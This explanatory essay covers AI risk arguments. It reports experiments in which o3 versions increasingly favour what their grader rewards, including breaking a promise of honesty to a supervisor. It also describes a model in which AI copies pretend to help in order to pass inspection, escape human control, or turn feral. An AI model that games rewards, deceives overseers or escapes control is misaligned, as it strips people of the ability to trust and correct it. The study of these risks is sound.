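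Telling the model only what the grader favoured would not have worked, because the model might assume that users wanted the same thing. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. When the grader and another authority directly conflicted, the test gave the right answer for three models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership.

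They then applied it to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a capability training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average. In conflicts between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, the results changed comparatively little. That makes it less likely that later versions were just more responsive to the documents in general.

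In another test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
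| Late | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The late version was usually honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game reward-hacked by driving in circles to collect points, though it had no concept of reward. A model that refrains from cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. The two may still be linked. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of another OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour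 by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

These findings don't show that OpenAI's released version of o3 was a reward-seeker, since the versions studied had no safety training. The trend also varied between tests, all of which involved programming. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may need more training than Olmo had, or may depend on the tasks. We can't tell which from one failed replication, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

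### Selection among behaviours

Why would training make a model more interested in its grader? Part of the answer looks surprisingly like natural selection, though it happens inside a single model. A model has many possible ways of responding to a task, and reinforcement learning makes the better-rewarded ones more common. In a simple form:

change in a behaviour's share = step size × its current share × (its reward − average reward)

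Biologists apply the same formula, the replicator equation, to types of organism in a population, with fitness in place of reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin's 1997 theorem that one simple learning rule approaches this equation as its steps get smaller. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a "replicator-like" equation, with added noise, for reinforcement learning in language models.

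Suppose a model solves problems honestly 90% of the time and cheats the other 10%. It passes 50% of the problems it solves honestly and 90% of those it cheats on. The average reward is 0.54. With a step size of 0.1, cheating rises from 10% to 10.36% after one step and to about 86% after 100 steps.

The analogy between evolution and training is inexact. Rewarding one response in a neural network also changes the probability of similar ones, whereas hares don't become more common when rabbits have more young. The equation for language models includes a term for this effect on similar responses. A model that earns rewards by cheating on one task may therefore cheat more on others.

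Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. The paper predicts that making training more varied without using more computing power will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion from a simpler model, in which reward-seeking could start out very rare and still take over if training was varied enough.

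Suppose, for example, that each reward makes the habits that earned it 1% stronger, and a model receives 1,000 rewards. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task becomes about 21,000 times stronger. If they come equally from 100 tasks, each with its own trick, each trick receives 10 rewards and becomes only about 10% stronger. But the habit of working out what the grader will reward helps on every task, so it can still become 21,000 times stronger.

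The habit of working out what the user wants would grow just as fast as reward-seeking, as long as the grader rewarded it every time. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader's rewards differ from what the user wants, for example when a grader passes code that the user would reject. So varied training needn't produce reward-seekers, but it makes the quality of the graders more important.

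### A different failure from ours

The o3 results support the weak reading of the argument from inclusive fitness. A model can behave as its developers intend while pursuing something else.

But they fit the strong reading poorly. People ended up caring little about what natural selection favoured, while o3 became more sensitive to what its training rewarded. A person who resembled the late version of o3 would learn about genetics and then donate sperm to have more offspring. The problem with o3 was a gap between what developers wanted and what graders rewarded. Evolution has no such gap, because nobody was using natural selection to get what they wanted.

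Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a reward-seeker is still an AI that doesn't want what its developers wanted. It might also be pleasing the grader only as a means to some stranger goal, which the experiment can't rule out. Both points are fair, but if an AI that ignores its reward and an AI that pursues it would both confirm the comparison with evolution, developers can't use the comparison to predict which they will get. To predict that, they need to test actual models. The mathematics of selection is still useful because it also describes how behaviours spread in training, and this use doesn't depend on the example of contraception.

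Developers also need to know which failure they are facing, because the remedies differ. If an agent has learned to run to the right, they can move the coin around during training until it learns to look for the coin. But if a model has learned to work out what its grader rewards, more varied tasks may only give it more practice at doing that.

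## Gorillas, predators and parasites

If training leaves a very capable AI with the wrong goal, the danger depends heavily on how a conflict between it and people would turn out. Two precedent arguments seem to lead to opposite conclusions. The comparison of people to gorillas implies that people would be at the machines' mercy, while the comparison of AI to predators and parasites implies that neither side would win outright.

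### The gorilla problem

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell describes the gorilla problem, the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to the human lineage. Gorillas now have, Russell writes, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow" (quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). In *If We Succeed* (2022), he makes the same argument without the gorilla example. Intelligence gives people power over other species, so if they build something more intelligent, they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves.

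A species can be in the gorilla's position without dying out. In the early 1980s, about 250 mountain gorillas were left in the Virunga Mountains of central Africa. Rangers and vets have since helped raise that number to about 600. People caused both the decline and the recovery, and the gorillas had no control over either.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people have power over chimpanzees. A machine could likewise have power over people even if it were worse than them at some things.

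A better objection is that the gorilla example doesn't show where the power comes from. Brock complains in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026) that listeners get a picture of helplessness but no account of what abilities a machine would need to put people in that position. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People were probably about as intelligent 50,000 years ago as they are now, but they had little power over gorillas then. They gained it by building up knowledge over many generations, working in large groups and making better tools.

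Carlsmith adds that AI systems could also form groups and develop technology, so they may gain power for the same reasons humans did. But only one species has ever gained this kind of power, and we can't tell from one example how large an advantage a machine would need. The comparison also assumes a conflict. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) first supposes, like the basic case for AI risk, that a very capable system has a bad goal and that nobody can correct it, and then uses the gorilla problem only to illustrate what might happen next.

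### Why predators rarely finish off their prey

Boudry thinks feral AI, which would reproduce outside human control, could wipe people out only if it improved too fast for anyone to respond. He finds that implausible because predators rarely kill all their prey and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts.

The standard explanation for predators comes from equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra worked out independently in the 1920s:

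change in prey = prey born − prey caught

dN/dt = rN − aNP

change in predators = predators born − predators that die

dP/dt = eaNP − mP

N and P are the numbers of prey and predators. The prey would grow at rate r if nothing hunted them, and each predator catches them at rate a. Each catch adds e new predators on average, and predators die at rate m.

Suppose hares reproduce at a rate of one new hare per hare a year, each lynx catches 2% of the hares a year, it takes 500 hares to produce one new lynx, and lynx die at a rate of 40% a year. With 10,000 hares and 50 lynx, neither population changes. Each lynx catches 200 hares a year, so 50 lynx catch the 10,000 that are born, which is enough food to produce 20 new lynx and replace the 20 that die. If a hard winter leaves only 1,000 hares, lynx are born at a rate of 2 a year but still die at a rate of 20. As the number of lynx falls, the hares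 start to recover.

This protection depends on the lynx having nothing else to eat. If other food supports births at a rate f, the second equation becomes:

dP/dt = eaNP + fP − mP

When f is at least as large as m, the predators can maintain their numbers even after this prey is gone. Sixty such predators, hunting as efficiently as the lynx, would kill 1.2 prey a year per prey animal, while the prey would produce only 1. A prey population of 10,000 would fall below one animal in about 46 years, even if the number of predators never grew.

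Something similar happened on Macquarie Island, between New Zealand and Antarctica. Cats and a native parakeet lived there together for about 60 years. Then sealers introduced rabbits, which gave the cats food all year round, and the parakeet was gone within two decades. The weka, a predatory bird that people had also introduced, probably contributed.

Even a predator's complete dependence on its prey may not save the prey. In the 1930s the biologist Georgy Gause put a single-celled predator into test tubes with its only prey. The predators ate all the prey and then starved. When Gause added sediment for the prey to hide in, the predators starved and the prey survived. The basic predator-prey equations don't capture this danger because they allow a population to shrink to a thousandth of an animal and then grow back.

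### Why a virus can stay deadly

Parasites also depend on other living things, and many can't spread from a dead host. Biologists once inferred from this that parasites generally evolve to become harmless, and that a deadly one must be new to its host. A virus that Australia released in 1950 to control rabbits helped change their minds.

According to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, myxoma virus causes only a harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American relative of the European rabbit. The original strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the European rabbits it infected. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly weaker strains had become dominant within two years. They still killed 90% to 99% of infected rabbits, but more slowly, which gave mosquitoes more time to spread the virus.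 According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, very mild strains also did badly, because the rabbits' immune systems could control them.

A simple formula shows why a strain between these extremes can spread best. If deaths from other causes are ignored, the number of rabbits that one infected rabbit goes on to infect is:

R = β ÷ (α + γ)

Here β is the rate at which an infected rabbit passes on the virus, α is the rate at which infected rabbits die of it, and γ is the rate at which they recover. In this made-up example, β is 0.2 a day for every strain.

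| Strain | Deaths per day (α) | Recoveries per day (γ) | Average days infectious | Rabbits infected (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deadly | 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Intermediate | 0.03 | 0.01 | 25 | 5 |
| Mild | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 2 |

The intermediate strain spreads fastest even though it kills three quarters of the rabbits it infects. *Virulence evolution in response to vaccination* describes how Roy Anderson and Robert May reached a similar result from the Australian data. Like the example here, their analysis assumed that all strains were equally easy to pass on.

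The rabbits were also evolving resistance, which made weaker strains less successful. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that strains from the 1990s caused a lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, whose ancestors had not been through the epidemic. Some of these strains killed the rabbits faster than the original virus had. So selection first made the virus less deadly and then, apparently, deadlier.

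Biologists now expect a parasite to evolve towards whatever level of harm spreads it best, and that level can be high. Rabbits are still common in Australia, which fits Boudry's claim that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts, but most infected rabbits died. If people and feral AI reached a similar balance, humanity would survive a catastrophe worse than any in its history.

### What happens when species first meet

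Boudry's generalisation is best supported for species that have long lived together, and those are a biased sample. Suppose 100 predators reach new islands and ten exterminate their main prey within a century. An ecologist who surveys the islands later will find 90 predators living alongside their prey, and might conclude that extermination never happens. AI would be a newcomer, so what happened when species first met is more relevant.

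*Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) linked introduced mammalian predators to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species. These 142 species make up 58% of modern extinctions in the three groups. According to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, rodents contributed to 75 of the extinctions and cats to 63, and some species were affected by both.

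Most of the damage was on islands. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* notes that islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500. Many island birds had evolved without predatory mammals, so they nested on the ground or had lost the ability to fly. *Responses of New Zealand forest birds to management of introduced mammals* reports that New Zealand has lost 40% to 50% of its native bird species since people arrived. On most continents, by contrast, introduced predators threaten comparatively few species, according to The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world’s animals to extinction*.

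Australia is the main exception. It has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788, and most researchers blame cats and foxes for much of the loss. In 2025 Arian Wallach and Erick Lundgren argued that the evidence for this view was not compelling, but *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* replies that several lines of evidence implicate cats and foxes in most of the extinctions.

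Disease can do similar damage. Trade in animals helped spread chytrid, a fungus that attacks the skin of amphibians. Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, linked it to the decline of at least 501 species, including 90 presumed extinct. Only 12% of the species that declined showed signs of recovery. On Dominica, the population of one large frog species fell by over 85% in less than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

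Chytrid can survive the loss of a host species because it has so many others. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* says that scientists had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 species they sampled. Some of these species carry it without much harm and can pass it to frogs that die from it. The cats on Macquarie Island were in a similar position, because they could live on rabbits as the parakeets disappeared.

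The figures for chytrid are less certain than those for cats and rats. In *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) found that scientists had confirmed the disease in only 14% of the threatened or extinct species supposedly at risk from it. Scheele and colleagues had eight more years of research to use, but other scientists objected in 2020 that much of their evidence was impossible to check. The 501 species are only about 6% of all known amphibians, so even this exceptionally destructive fungus has not harmed most of them.

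People were once newcomers to the Americas, and after they arrived, more than two thirds of the large mammals in North America and about four fifths of those in South America died out, including mammoths and giant ground sloths. The climate was changing at the same time, and researchers still argue about how much of the loss it explains. But earlier warm periods had not caused extinctions on this scale. Africa, where large animals had lived alongside human ancestors for millions of years, lost less than a quarter of its large mammals.

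The hunters need not have been numerous or especially bloodthirsty, because large mammals breed slowly. If a population of 100,000 could grow by at most 3% a year, and hunters killed 5% a year, it would disappear in less than 600 years. The hunters would not starve as it shrank, because they could also eat deer, fish and plants. Nobody had to want the animals to die out, and the decline might have been too slow for anyone to notice.

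A newcomer can also cause great harm without hunting or infecting anything. More than two billion years ago, cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, water and carbon dioxide, released enough oxygen to change the atmosphere permanently. Oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time. Nobody knows how many kinds died out, because microbes leave so few fossils, though popular accounts often call this a mass extinction. Some survived where oxygen doesn't reach, and their descendants still live in mud and in animals' guts. The cyanobacteria didn't depend on the microbes they poisoned, so the damage didn't slow them down.

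These are the most destructive cases, and most introduced species cause no extinctions. In 2023 IPBES, an international panel on biodiversity, counted more than 37,000 species that people had established in new places, and found evidence of harm for about 3,500 of them. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* concludes that introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to wipe out native species. This is mildly encouraging, because feral AI would probably compete with people for electricity and land rather than prey on them. But competition can also do serious harm. People threaten gorillas by turning forests into farms as well as by hunting them.

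The newcomers that did exterminate others could usually survive without their victims, who had no defences against them. So two questions about AI are whether it would still need people and whether people would have time to prepare.

### Does AI need people?

At present, AI depends completely on people, who run the power stations, make the chips and repair the data centres. An AI that killed them would soon stop working. Samuel Butler predicted that such dependence would make machines kind. Lo and Zhao begin their November 2026 paper with his prediction. They examine when it would hold, using their model, in which people restore helpful copies of AI after a shared fault.

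In the model, the human population would grow without AI. Helpful copies speed up that growth, self-serving ones slow it down, and both have more influence as AI becomes more numerous relative to people:

human growth = growth without AI + influence × (helpful share × benefit − self-serving share × harm)

Natural selection determines what share of AI copies are helpful. If AI can't repair itself and people always restore the right copies, that share is the chance of a fault in each AI generation divided by the fraction of resources that helping uses. With a 2% chance of a fault and helping using 10% of resources, selection favours a population in which 20% of copies are helpful at any time. If AI can also repair itself, the share falls, and it reaches zero once AI's own capacity for repair is about a fifth of what people provide.

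Even a population that is 20% helpful may not be helpful enough. Suppose the human population would grow by 1% a year without AI. At AI's greatest influence, entirely helpful AI would add 3 percentage points and entirely self-serving AI would subtract 3. People then need at least a third of the copies to be helpful:

1 + 3 × 1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = 0

At 20%, the human population would shrink by 0.8% a year. So if AI could keep growing without people, it could go on giving them a little help as they died out.

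The outcome is different if AI can't repair itself at all and people become less able to repair it as their numbers fall. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI grew and the human population declined. With fewer people to make repairs, each fault destroyed more of the AI. The AI population collapsed and people recovered, much as hares do when lynx starve. Lo and Zhao prove that in this case the human population can't shrink towards zero for good. But their equations, like Lotka and Volterra's, allow a population to recover from a fraction of one individual. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the outcome in Gause's test tubes, where the predators ate all the prey and then starved.

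When AI can repair itself and grow without people, people and AI can end up in a race. A growing human population can restore more copies, which gives AI more reason to be helpful and lets the human population grow further. A shrinking population has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model 1,000 times, varying only the timing of the faults, and people won the race within ten human generations in 52% of the runs. In one successful run, five faults during the first human generation slowed the AI down while people were still gaining strength, whereas one unsuccessful run had only one fault in that period.

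Lo and Zhao chose the numbers behind the 52% for illustration, so it is not an estimate of humanity's chances. Their model usually assumes that AI adapts instantly to new conditions, and they describe the thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts. Their more general result is that dependence restrains AI only as long as the dependence lasts. This agrees with what happened on Macquarie Island when cats no longer needed parakeets. AI would stop depending on people once robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories on their own.

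### Time to adapt

The rabbits in Australia evolved resistance because they breed quickly and the virus killed nearly all the rabbits that lacked it. People couldn't evolve resistance to AI in that way. Lo and Zhao count each cycle of training and release as one AI generation, which gives 25 to 120 AI generations for every human one.

But people can adapt without evolving. They can write new security software within days of an attack and, unlike dodos, can study a danger before it arrives. Boudry's example of computer viruses is therefore a better guide than rabbits or hares, although both the attackers and the defenders in that example were human.

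Lo and Zhao's model suggests that controls could fail if people set them badly. Suppose helping people reduces a copy's offspring by 10%, pretending to help by 15% and escaping human control by 20%, while inspectors misjudge one copy in ten. Helpful copies then spread fastest only if failing inspection reduces a copy's offspring by between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is lighter, openly selfish copies spread fastest. If it is heavier, copies that pretend to help do, because in the model they always pass inspection, while helpful copies are sometimes punished by mistake.

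Good behaviour may also disappear after control ends. If helping leaves a copy with 5% fewer offspring and no longer brings any reward, the ratio of entirely helpful copies to selfish ones falls to about 8% of its former value within 50 AI generations, which could pass in a single human generation.

The pace of improvement matters more than any of these figures. If AI improves in small steps, people can learn from each system before they face the next, somewhat as African animals lived alongside hunters who gradually became more skilled. A sudden jump would be more like the arrival of skilled hunters in the Americas. Boudry thinks a sudden jump is unlikely and cites the balance between predators and prey as a reason. But predators and prey usually both change slowly, so their balance isn't evidence of how quickly software will improve. That depends on computing power and on how much of the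 research AI can do by itself.

### Would other AI defend people?

Boudry accepts in a footnote that people helped exterminate many large mammals. He treats this as an exception because it set a uniquely intelligent species with advanced tools against animals that were large and dumb. But the gorilla problem concerns an unusually large gap in intelligence, so the exception matches superhuman AI more closely than the rule does. Boudry replies that feral AI would also have to compete with well-behaved AI on our side, an ally that mammoths didn't have.

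Some island birds could do nothing about introduced mammals such as rats, but humans, a more capable species, removed the mammals for them. People have attempted more than 1,200 eradications of introduced mammals from islands, and *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* gives an average success rate of 85%. Native species have often recovered afterwards. This supports Boudry's view that the weaker side can survive if it has a strong enough defender.

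AI defenders would have a harder job than the people who clear rats from islands. People are far more intelligent than rats, and the sea makes it hard for new rats to arrive. Feral AI might be as capable as the systems hunting it, and could spread through any computer connected to the internet. The defenders might also be the same model as the attackers, or a closely related one, and share its flaws. At least one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but refusing to join an attack does not defend anyone against it.

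Defenders would still have some advantages. People could give them far more computing power than an escaped system could easily steal, and let them inspect networks that the escaped system would have to enter secretly. Boudry's arms race would be a reasonable expectation if most AI systems were trustworthy and feral ones started out rare, but much less so if a flaw in training affected most of the leading systems at once.

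Successful defence could also leave people in the gorillas' position. Rangers protect mountain gorillas from poachers, but the gorillas didn't choose the rangers and can't dismiss them. People who depended on more capable AI systems for their safety would be better off than the gorillas only while they could still correct or replace those systems.
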